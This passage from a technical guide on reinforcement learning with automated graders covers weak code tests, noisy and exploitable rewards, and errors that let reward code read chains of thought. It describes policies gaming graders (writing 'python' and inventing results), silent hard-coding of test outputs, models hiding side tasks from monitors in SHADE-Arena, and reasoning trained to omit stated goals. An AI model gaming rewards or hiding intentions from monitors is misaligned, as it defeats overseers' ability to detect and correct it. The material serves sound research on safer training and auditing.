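| R2E-Gym training data (Rajan) | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces training data (Rajan) | 2.3% |

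Rajan's rates are lower partly because the criterion was stricter. A patch counted only if it differed from the reference on a case that the problem description covers and a language model judged the difference harmful. In the SWE-smith data, 60.7% of the patches behaved differently from the reference on some input. The tasks and models also differ, so the table can't show which set has the best tests.

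### Tests tied to one solution

Most collections of software tasks come from GitHub. The model reads an issue, which is a user's description of a problem. The hidden tests come from the developer who fixed it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, explains that the usual check on these tests is that they fail on the original code and pass on the developer's fix. A different correct fix could still fail them. The Qwen Team found some tests that checked something unrelated to the issue, and others that required the output to reproduce the developer's spelling mistakes.

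Zhang, Xu and colleagues found tests that reject correct fixes in 55% of 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks. Two language models flagged suspicious checks, and a flagged check counted only if it rejected an alternative fix that one of the models had written from the issue. About half of the faulty tasks required behavior that wasn't requested in the issue. Others required an unspecified function name, an exact piece of text or an arbitrary design choice. In one task, the fix had to add a warning whose wording the issue didn't specify, but the test accepted only the developer's exact sentence.

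The 55% may be somewhat high, because it depends on the models' judgment of what counts as a reasonable fix. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 flagged checks without seeing the models' verdicts and agreed that 33 required information the model didn't have. The repairs support many of the verdicts, though. Adding one sentence to a task description raised the model's successes on that task from zero to seven out of eight.

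Tests that reject correct fixes are most common in tasks that appear very hard. In a sample of 512 SWE-Gym tasks, 74% of those the model never solved had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A success rate of zero is therefore poor evidence that a task is difficult.

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The same selection affects this well-known figure, because the audit covered only 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. If all the other tasks were sound, the share for the whole benchmark would be about 16%.

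### Adding tests and repairing tasks

More tests catch more wrong programs, but the expected outputs usually come from a reference solution, which can be wrong too. Liu, Xia and colleagues found errors in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One, meant to check whether a date is valid, rejected December 31 because it was missing a pair of parentheses. If a test used that solution's output for December 31 as the expected answer, every correct program would fail it.

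Chambon and colleagues kept a generated test only if human solutions agreed on the output. This check and further filtering left 2,723 of 12,275 programming problems. A large test suite can be cut down to run faster. Liu, Xia and colleagues selected about 16 tests per HumanEval task that caught nearly as many wrong programs as the full set of 764.

New tests can also depend on behavior particular to the reference solution. Before the main evaluation in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues inspected their strengthened tests and found this problem in 53 tasks. They revised or removed those tests.

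Tests written by language models need to be checked against both wrong and correct patches. Rajan had a model write tests to block known wrong patches, and of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch. The faults included wrong import paths and checks that required the opposite of the documented behavior. The sample is small, from 11 tasks and one model, but running each test on the reference patch takes little compute and catches these faults.

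A test that passes on the reference may also pass on the wrong patch. In the run without a reference check, a language model judged that the new tests had repaired seven of eight tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan's later pipeline, which required each test to pass on the reference and fail on the wrong patch, produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith data.

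Blocking one known wrong patch is easier than separating correct patches from wrong ones in general. Rajan cites *SWEPatchTest* (2026), in which only 9.21% of model-written test suites accepted the correct patches and rejected the wrong ones. That benchmark left out problems that models could consistently reproduce with a test, so the rate on ordinary tasks is probably higher.

If a test requires something that isn't in the issue, adding the requirement to the task description can be better than changing the test. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tried this 588 times, and 184 of the repaired tasks passed a second audit. Human repair is slow. According to Rajan, the team behind SWE-Bench Pro V2 spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of 731 tasks. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the repaired benchmark and found wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 of them.

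A formal proof can replace the tests. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) points out that a proof covers every input, while tests cover only a sample. But someone has to write a precise specification first, and a program can satisfy a specification that doesn't match what the user wanted.

### Partial credit

With all-or-nothing rewards, a program that passes 99 of 100 tests gets the same reward as one that passes none. Some programmers instead set the reward to the share of tests passed. The table compares the two schemes on the sorting example, using a correct program, the program that never sorts, and one that always returns an empty list.

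| Program | Three tests, all or nothing | Four tests, all or nothing | Four tests, share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Never sorts | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Always empty | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

If these three programs form a GRPO group, the program that never sorts gets an advantage of +0.71 under the first scheme, −0.71 under the second and +0.27 under the third. Partial credit therefore reinforces this wrong program even though it fails the fourth test.

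The effect is stronger if the group has no correct program. Suppose it contains the program that never sorts and two that always return an empty list. All-or-nothing grading gives every program zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. With partial credit, the program that never sorts gets an advantage of +1.41, the same as a correct program would get if the other two failed. This helps if the model can later add the missing sort, but it also makes the wrong program more likely.

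Partial credit works especially badly if most tests check existing behavior. Suppose a software task has two fail-to-pass tests and 98 pass-to-pass tests. A patch that changes nothing passes 98 of the 100 tests and gets a reward of 0.98. A safer version gives credit only for fail-to-pass tests, and only if the patch breaks no pass-to-pass tests.

Rewards for speed raise a similar problem, because a fast program can be wrong. When Chambon and colleagues directly rewarded shorter running times, the share of programs that were both correct and reasonably fast rose by 15%, but the share that were correct at any speed fell by 2% to 4%. They also tested rewards that give credit for speed only to programs that pass every correctness test.

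## What grading errors do to training

How much a grading error harms training depends less on how often the grader makes it than on whether the policy can learn to cause it. In one experiment, a model reached nearly normal accuracy even though 40% of its rewards were inverted. In another, accuracy fell to almost zero because of an error that the grader rarely made at first.

### A simple model of random errors

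Suppose a grader accepts wrong responses with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects correct ones with probability $\rho^-$, and nothing else about the response matters. A correct response then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

This quantity is Youden's index, not the training objective that $J$ stood for earlier. A perfect grader has $J = 1$.

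With 5% false positives and 25% false negatives, a correct response earns 0.75 on average and a wrong one earns 0.05, so the difference, $J$, is 0.70. If half of a large group is correct, the mean reward is 0.40, and subtracting it gives average advantages of +0.35 and −0.35, compared with +0.5 and −0.5 under a perfect grader. The average update points in the same direction but is 70% as large. The random variation in the updates stays about the same, so an equally reliable gradient requires about twice as many responses ($1/J^2 \approx 2$).

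If $J = 0$, correct and wrong responses get the same average reward, so the reward carries no information about correctness. A grader that flips a coin and one that accepts everything both have $J = 0$. If $J$ is negative, wrong responses get a higher average reward than correct ones. For example, when both error rates are 60%, $J$ is −0.2 and training makes the policy worse.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same threshold from a simplified model of GRPO. When $J$ is positive, the share of wrong responses shrinks toward zero, and noise mainly changes how long learning takes. If $J$ is negative, that share grows until wrong responses dominate.

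The scaling by $J$ is exact only if the code doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. If it does, the scaling also depends on how often the policy succeeds. With a grader that accepts 5% of wrong responses and rejects 25% of correct ones, the gap between a correct and a wrong response's advantage shrinks to 65% of its error-free size on a prompt that the policy solves 10% of the time, and to 45% on one that it solves 90% of the time.

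This may be one reason why two graders with the same $J$ can give different results. Gupta and Joshi report that in the code-generation experiments from *Rate or Fate?*, training with a perfect grader led to a score of 20.8. With $J = 0.3$, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. Suppose the policy solves a problem 20% of the time. After the division, a grader with 10% false positives and 60% false negatives leaves a gap of 0.82. Swapping the two rates reduces the gap to 0.63.

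With a KL penalty, grading errors permanently lower accuracy instead of only delaying learning. Suppose the reference model is evenly split between a right and a wrong answer and $\beta = 0.5$. Under a perfect grader, the best policy gives the right answer 88% of the time. Under a grader with $J = 0.70$, the right answer earns on average only 0.70 more than the wrong one, and the best policy gives it 80% of the time.

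### Flipping rewards at random

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems. They picked questions at random and inverted the rewards of all four responses to each one. With 40% of questions inverted, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, training failed.

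The model may not have needed to learn much mathematics, though. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded phrases such as "first, I need to". Accuracy rose from 5% to a peak of 70.21%, then fell as the responses grew so long that they hit the length limit before giving an answer. Rewarding phrases can't teach much mathematics, so most of the rise probably came from abilities the model already had. This makes the experiment weaker evidence that noisy rewards can teach a model something new.

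Llama-3.1-8B was much less tolerant of noise. According to Gupta and Joshi, it collapsed with 30% of questions inverted, although $J$ was still 0.4, where the simple model predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to weaker reasoning ability, since Llama also did worse than Qwen without noise.

It also matters whether errors affect a whole group of responses or only some of them. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained two models on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, using the share of tests passed as the reward. They flipped 10% of the test results in four ways, all with $J = 0.8$. The table gives the best score on 90 validation problems.

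| What the code flipped together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for a group of responses | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results across a group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each result separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flipping every grade in a group replaces each reward $r$ with $1 - r$, which reverses the sign of each advantage but keeps its size. If each group is flipped with probability $p$, each advantage averages $(1-2p)$ times its correct value, so the unflipped groups outweigh the flipped ones whenever $p$ is below 50%.

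Flipping the rewards of individual responses changes which responses in a group look best. Suppose all eight responses to a prompt are wrong and the rewards are 0 or 1. Flipping the whole group gives eight rewards of 1, so the advantages are still zero. Flipping each reward independently with a probability of 10% creates at least one false success in 57% of such groups, and a lone false success gets an advantage of +2.65.

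Lv and colleagues chose not to flip single responses because they expected such flips to slow learning without affecting the final result much. The runs in the table suggest otherwise, but there are only one or two for each kind of single-response noise.

Plesner and colleagues tested whole-group flips on Qwen3 8B, with three to six runs per setting. Late in training, the average score was within 1 point of the clean runs at noise rates up to 20%, about 2 points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. These estimates are imprecise. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The code never flipped a penalty for missing code blocks, so part of the reward stayed reliable at every noise rate.

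Errors shared within a group can also remove its advantages instead of reversing them. Suppose a grader rejects all the correct responses in a group with probability 25% and, independently, accepts all the wrong ones with probability 5%. Both errors occur in 1.25% of groups, which reverses the advantages. Exactly one occurs in 27.5%, which makes all the rewards equal and leaves no gradient. The other 71.25% of groups are unaffected. The average advantage is again 0.70 times the clean one, but here most of the reduction comes from groups with no gradient.

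### Errors the policy can learn to cause

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which depend on something in the question or response besides correctness. For example, a grader might accept any response that contains a certain word. The policy can learn to write that word, which raises the false positive rate during training, so a value of $J$ measured before training no longer applies.

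Researchers trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task for which they had a perfect grader, and introduced one kind of grading error at a time. Both models started at about 20% accuracy and trained for 500 steps.

| Grader's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
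| Rejects responses with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Rewarding "Certainly" did limited damage because the models could write the word first and then do the arithmetic as before. Once every response contained it, every response earned a reward of 1 and learning stopped. The models earned the reward for "python" by writing Python-like code that was never run, then making up a result. Training reinforced this habit instead of working out the sum.

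Egashira and colleagues predict the outcome from two measurements on the untrained model. One is how often the pattern appears. The other is its conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect grader would give to responses containing the pattern. It is positive if those responses tend to be better than others to the same question. They tested the idea by training OLMo with about 60 different three-word phrases as triggers, including these four:

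| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

"Reason step by" and "Let me verify" have nearly the same conditional advantage, but "reason step by" was common enough for training to reinforce it, and the model ended up repeating its instructions. "Let me verify" was rarer, and the model learned to solve the problems without it.

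A false positive does no harm if the policy never finds it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the error that destroyed the other two models had no effect on it. The original models also didn't exploit the word when the grader rewarded it only half the time. One likely reason is that a correct answer always earned 1, while a wrong one with "python" earned 0.5 on average. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result to a low conditional advantage, but that can't be right, because conditional advantage is calculated using a perfect grader and doesn't depend on how often the faulty one errs.

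Reducing false positives can make training worse. Egashira and colleagues took a grader that accepted answers close to the right one and made it accept errors in only one direction, such as overestimates. This grader accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but final accuracy was lower, probably because the reward pushed the policy's answers in that direction. The grader in Xin's audit that accepted off-by-one answers above 10,000 also made a systematic error, but the policy can exploit it only with an almost correct answer.

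Language models used as graders make errors of this kind even when no one introduces them. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94.26% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the grader accepted as an answer. In another study, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

Plesner and colleagues saw a milder decline when a 4-billion-parameter model judged whether programs would pass their tests. The true score peaked at 0.704 early in training and fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. The true score peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. Each result comes from one run, so the comparison can't show which of the judges' differences mattered.

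Occasional access to a perfect grader helps. When Egashira and colleagues used one at every tenth step, the runs that had stalled mostly recovered. They had to use one at every second step to prevent the collapse caused by "python".

### False negatives

Systematic false negatives are usually less harmful, because a policy that learns to avoid them must still answer correctly to earn a reward. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues rejected every response in English. Almost no correct answer earned a reward at first, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and its arithmetic then improved. OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. If the grader rejects every answer in one subject, the policy can't avoid the errors and learns nothing about that subject.

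False negatives from ordinary math graders do make training less effective. *TinyV*, by Xu and colleagues, uses a small language model to recheck rejected answers and compares training with and without those checks. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the false negatives raised the final score from 51.82% to 54.46%. This modest gain is a net effect, because the small model may also have accepted some wrong answers, but the study doesn't report how many.

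### A preregistered test of weak code tests

Injected errors are useful for finding causes, but they may not resemble the errors in real test suites. In July 2026, Zhang published a direct comparison of training with weak and strong tests. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main questions and the criteria for answering them before seeing the results.

Two sets of runs trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the same 250 MBPP tasks. Each set had five seeds and lasted 400 steps, with eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. The sets used the same amount of computation and differed only in whether responses earned rewards for passing the original tests or the extended ones.

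The final evaluation used 292 tasks that neither set of models had trained on, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval. Zhang scored both sets with extended tests. The preregistered question was whether training with weak tests would lower accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Training reward | 8.37 points higher with weak tests |
| Accuracy on new tasks | 0.20 points higher with strong tests |
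| 90% interval for the accuracy difference | −0.42 to +0.74 points |

The weak tests inflated the training reward but had little measurable effect on accuracy. Both sets of models improved by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, so weak tests could have erased at least half of the gain and stayed within a 1.5-point margin. The interval rules out a loss that large, but not a loss of about a third of the gain.

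The policy didn't learn to exploit the weak tests more over time. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was wrong, so training reinforced only wrong code in those groups. The share of such groups didn't grow during training.

Zhang argues that training selected mistakes the model was already making. Untrained models produced the same characteristic wrong outputs on most of the tasks where false positives persisted. A likely reason for the lack of growth is that each weak test suite has its own gaps. Writing "python" earned a reward on every arithmetic problem, but a wrong program that passes the three tests for one task won't pass the tests for the next.

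Zhang could also predict where the errors would occur by sampling 16 programs per task before training and counting those that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. On tasks with at least one such program, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the remaining tasks.

Two other small models, from DeepSeek and Llama, showed the same concentration of errors. Zhang also trained both for 800 steps, with three seeds each, and found no growth in false positives, though a moderate increase could have gone undetected in the Llama runs. The study doesn't cover larger models or longer programming tasks, where a policy may have more ways to pass a test without solving the problem.

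### Random rewards that raised scores

A reward assigned at random has $J = 0$, so the simple model predicts no improvement. But in *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Rulin Shao and colleagues, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500. The gain is smaller, but still present, when measured from the higher starting score that Chandak and colleagues cite. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

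Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations. The original paper attributes the gains to PPO's clip, which favors tokens that already have a high probability under the policy. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the upper limit for a token with a probability of 0.9 is 1.08, which no probability can reach. A token with a probability of 0.01 stops being reinforced at 0.012. Random rewards push both tokens up and down equally often, but the clip limits the upward pushes only for the rare one. Training therefore strengthens existing habits, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a helpful habit of reasoning by writing code.

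The second explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.60% of them, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that the model couldn't have memorized, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

A third group of researchers argues that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains. They also found improvements in some non-Qwen models, which they attribute to the strength of the original model. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so none of them settles the question. Memorization would cast the most doubt on other research on noise, because much of it also tests Qwen models on MATH-500.

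### Why other studies find noise destructive

In their 2026 paper, *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang studied a different kind of error from Lv and Plesner, whose results the title seems to contradict. Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered scores across five mathematics tests by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

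Applying the simple model to one prompt at a time explains the difference. With a wrong reference, the grader rejects every correct response, so the false negative rate is 100% and $J = -\rho^+$. If the reference is an arbitrary number that the policy never produces, $J$ is zero and the prompt only wastes computing time. If the reference is a common mistake that accounts for 30% of the policy's wrong responses, $J$ is −0.30 and training reinforces that mistake. With resampled noise, the next attempt at the same question may be rewarded correctly, but a wrong reference gives the same wrong reward every time.

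Earlier work had found that training on answers that were supposedly all wrong lowered performance by only about 5%. In a blog post about Zhu and Kang's study, the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) explains that the drop was small because a significant portion of those answers were correct. Methods that correct the gradient for known error rates don't solve the problem of grading errors. They assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct, and one of them failed on Zhu and Kang's data even when given the true error rate.

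Training settings explain other disagreements. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which independent random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. The study used a KL penalty, a fixed number of passes through the data and no clipping. In a short follow-up run, restoring clipping recovered about 6 points.

### Unsettled questions

There is no good general answer to whether a grader should accept more false negatives to avoid false positives. Gupta and Joshi list Plesner and colleagues as recommending that tradeoff, in contrast to the advice in *Rate or Fate?* to maximize $J$, but the current version of Plesner and colleagues' paper no longer supports a general preference. In their test of unequal error rates, swapping the two rates leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged except in groups with format penalties, so the test couldn't have shown which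 error was worse.

Researchers also can't yet predict from a grader's code whether a policy will find an exploitable error. Conditional advantage worked well for fixed phrases in an arithmetic task, but computing it requires a perfect grader and a guess about which pattern to look for. No comparable theory covers errors that the policy discovers during training.

Research on grading errors has covered a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few policies had more than 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of grading errors in long agentic tasks, although audits have found exploitable graders in such tasks.

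## Controlling what text the reward code reads

A grader can score a response correctly and still give the wrong reward if it receives text it was not meant to score. The most important case is the chain of thought, which some developers keep out of the reward.

A reasoning model writes its chain of thought and its answer as one sequence of tokens, with markers between them. If only the answer should count, the training code has to split the sequence before grading. The difference between right and wrong code can be a single word:

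```
reward = grade(prompt, response.text)     # reasoning and answer
reward = grade(prompt, response.answer)   # answer only
```

Both lines run without an error, and for many responses they return the same reward. In a task with many steps, the model may reason before every action, so the code has to remove many separate stretches of reasoning and can easily miss some.

### Why developers keep reasoning out of the reward

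Models often write down what they are about to do, so developers can look for misbehavior by reading the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* lists this monitoring as one of the company's layers of defense, alongside safety training and behavioral testing.

A grader that penalizes bad intentions in the reasoning can teach a model to stop mentioning them. Suppose four responses each contain a program that passes every test, but two of the programs hard-code the expected outputs. The reasoning in one of those two responses mentions the hard-coding. The table gives the rewards with and without the grader having access to the reasoning, and the GRPO advantages with access.

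| Response | Reward, program only | Reward, program and reasoning | Advantage with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task (two responses) | 1 | 1 | +0.58 each |
| Hard-codes and doesn't say so | 1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Hard-codes and says so | 1 | 0 | −1.73 |

All four advantages are zero if the reward code doesn't read the reasoning, but if it does, training encourages silent hard-coding as strongly as a real solution. As the admissions disappeared, the training reward would improve and a monitor would find fewer problems, even if the model still hard-coded outputs.

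Chains of thought are incomplete even without this pressure. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the AI company's risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, expresses little confidence that any leading model's reasoning text fully describes how it reasons. But it argues that if a model needs many written steps to work something out, those steps should be visible in the text. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, makes a similar distinction in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT means chain of thought). It expects training against the reasoning mostly to remove thoughts that the model didn't need to write down. For example, a model can omit a passing remark about cheating more easily than a long calculation.

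### Errors in Claude's training

Anthropic had a policy against training on the chain of thought. In December 2025, it added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report published with the model, to clarify that it had continued to follow this policy (Anthropic, 2025).

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reward code see the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos Preview. The affected environments covered office tasks, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The error had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

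The reward code had access to the reasoning in 8% of episodes, but the reasoning may have changed the reward in far fewer. For example, a script that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total returns the same reward whatever the model wrote in its reasoning. One reader made this argument in the comments on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, and concluded that the error should have had no effect. Another replied that a reward model might well penalize a stated intention to cheat, even if it was only supposed to judge whether the task was complete.

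Anthropic's disclosure supports the reply, because it says that the reward code included preference models in some cases. These are reward models, so anything in the text can affect their scores. The reasoning can also affect the score from a rule-based grader. If the grader searches the whole response for a boxed answer and the final answer has no box, it may take a number from the chain of thought.

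Anthropic doesn't know how far the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its thoughts down. In SHADE-Arena, a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts with long chains of thought, compared with about 0% for previous models. In another test, replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase didn't reduce its performance in mathematics. That is good evidence against a hidden code in the wording, but it can't show whether the model leaves things out of its written reasoning.

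A separate error had already exposed reasoning during the training of Opus 4.6. It affected less than 0.01% of samples, but Redwood Research notes that these were concentrated near the end of training, when samples may have an unusually large influence on the final model. The older Claude Opus 4 also had its reasoning exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether avoiding this was a priority. Redwood speculates that many teams were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking every environment.

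The exposure continued in later models, though at a much lower rate by late May:

| Model | Share of episodes or samples exposed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, smaller error | Under 0.01% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 0.1% |

The figure for Opus 4.7 comes from the comments on Redwood Research's post. The Opus 4.8 figure is from Anthropic's *System Card* for the model (May 28, 2026), which again attributes the problem to technical errors.

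Comparing these models gives a rough check on whether the exposure mattered. Opus 4.8 had far less exposure than Opus 4.7, but the two were about equally good at hiding side tasks in SHADE-Arena. Mythos Preview had nearly the same exposure as Opus 4.7 and was much better than Opus 4.8 at hiding them. Exposure alone therefore doesn't explain Mythos Preview's result, and the model's greater general ability is a more likely cause. However, according to the same comments, Opus 4.8 had less control over its chain of thought than other recent Claude models, which is what we would expect if exposure teaches that control. The models differ in too many other ways for either comparison to settle the question.

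A model can also pick up habits from earlier models. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of older models, which had learned from still older ones. According to Anthropic, some of the earliest of these models had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Rewards for the answer can also affect the reasoning, because a model may not clearly separate the two. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Redwood's post, guesses that such indirect pressure has shaped Claude's reasoning more than the accidental exposure has.

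Reasoning can also become harder to monitor because it is harder to read. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes the model's reasoning as somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon.

### OpenAI's scan of past runs

In its April post, Redwood praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake. It had built a system to detect training on the chain of thought, and a scan of previous runs found language-model graders that had read the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (records of the model's attempts at tasks).

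OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have done much damage. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes three kinds of evidence:

- Graders with access to the reasoning agreed with graders without it about as often as two graders without it agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly.
- A score of how easily a monitor can learn from the chain of thought stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on its score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.
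- In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately rewarded properties of the reasoning. The amounts of training it tried didn't substantially change the properties it measured, and all but one experiment affected more samples than the accidental grading had in any released model.

Redwood's main objection is that the first two tests could miss a weak effect that still matters over a very large training run. For example, if two graders that can't see the reasoning disagree 3% of the time because their prompts differ, the comparison can't rule out a 1% effect from the reasoning.

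In one of Redwood's hypothetical cases, the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the reward only there. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning, and therefore the monitoring score, stayed the same. Such trajectories would make up

$$0.015 \times 0.001 = 1.5 \times 10^{-5}$$

of the total. The review gives $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$, which is ten times too high. Redwood guesses that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens, so the corrected share would be 150 million tokens, or 15,000 trajectories of 10,000 tokens each. That is still a lot of practice at omitting one kind of remark. But the correction weakens Redwood's suggestion that even this small share could exceed the training in almost any published experiment on the subject.

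Redwood also assumes that weak pressure adds up in proportion to its size. If the reasoning's effect on the reward is one ten-thousandth of the reward's usual spread, training on $N$ trajectories would change the reasoning about as much as training on $N/10{,}000$ trajectories graded entirely on their reasoning. This estimate would be too low for an algorithm like GRPO, which divides advantages by each group's standard deviation. Suppose a group of four responses would all score 8 out of 10, but the grader takes one point off one response for a remark in its chain of thought. That response gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had scored 0.

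A better measurement would compare each response's reward with and without access to the reasoning, and divide the typical difference by the reward's standard deviation. Redwood asks OpenAI to publish the average difference. The spread of the differences within each group would be more informative, because subtracting the group's mean reward removes any shift that affects all its responses equally.

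OpenAI partly addressed the objection with separate experiments, but these tested properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds. A rare remark about the model's goals might disappear faster or more slowly than those properties.

Despite these doubts, Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Its reviewer writes that the evidence removed 80% of the concern about deploying the models that the disclosure would otherwise have added. The reviewer gives about a 3% chance that the models learned to hide signs of goals OpenAI didn't intend. Even then, the reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to do something harmful. This assessment relies partly on trust because, although OpenAI answered Redwood's most important questions before publishing, some of its claims rest on evidence it didn't share. Redwood says the case wouldn't convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of selecting favorable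 results.

### Editing the reasoning and regrading

Redwood Research proposes a check that doesn't require knowing how the grader works:

1. Take a random sample of stored trajectories.
2. Change the reasoning in each one and leave everything else as it was.
3. Grade the original and the edited version.
4. See whether the reward changes.

If a grader always gives the same score to the same input, any change in score after editing the reasoning means the reward depends on the reasoning. A language model grader may score the same input differently each time, so the programmer also needs to regrade unedited trajectories to measure this variation and look for larger changes.

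A light paraphrase of the reasoning may leave the score unchanged even if the grader reads every word, while adding "I'll hard-code the expected outputs" is more likely to change it. If the reward includes a deliberate length penalty, the edited reasoning should have as many tokens as the original. If the reward doesn't change after an edit, the grader may still have received the reasoning. Searching the grader's input for a random string placed in the reasoning shows directly whether the text got through.

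A simpler method is to read a sample of the exact inputs that the graders received. If a share $p$ of the inputs contains reasoning, a random sample of $n$ inputs includes at least one that does with probability $1-(1-p)^n$.

| Share exposed | Chance of finding it in 100 inputs | Inputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | About 3,000 |
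| 0.01% | 1.0% | About 30,000 |

Someone who read 100 inputs and knew to look for reasoning would almost certainly have found the main error in Claude's training, but would probably have missed the smaller one in Opus 4.6. A program can edit and regrade 30,000 inputs, which is more than anyone is likely to read.

Sampling where errors are likely to cluster helps too. If a faulty environment exposes the reasoning in every episode, reading one input from each environment will find the error, however rarely training uses that environment. Redwood also suggests looking closely at the end of training. If 0.01% of all samples exposed the reasoning and all of them fell in the last 1% of the run, 1% of the samples in that stretch would be affected, and reading 100 inputs from it would catch the error 63% of the time.

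Before the first large run, developers may not have a representative sample of their environments, so they might find a fault only after a model has trained on it. They can still fix it before training the next model. Redwood estimates that noticing the main error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours of work, and that building a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These are outsiders' guesses, but they suggest that Anthropic could have protected Mythos Preview with little work.

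## Testing reward and advantage code

An agent often still learns something when its reinforcement learning code has bugs, so a rising learning curve is weak evidence that the code is correct. A better test compares the output of one part of the program with an answer known in advance. Most of these tests run in seconds without a graphics card, so programmers can run them before the first training run and again after every change.

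### Hand-computed values

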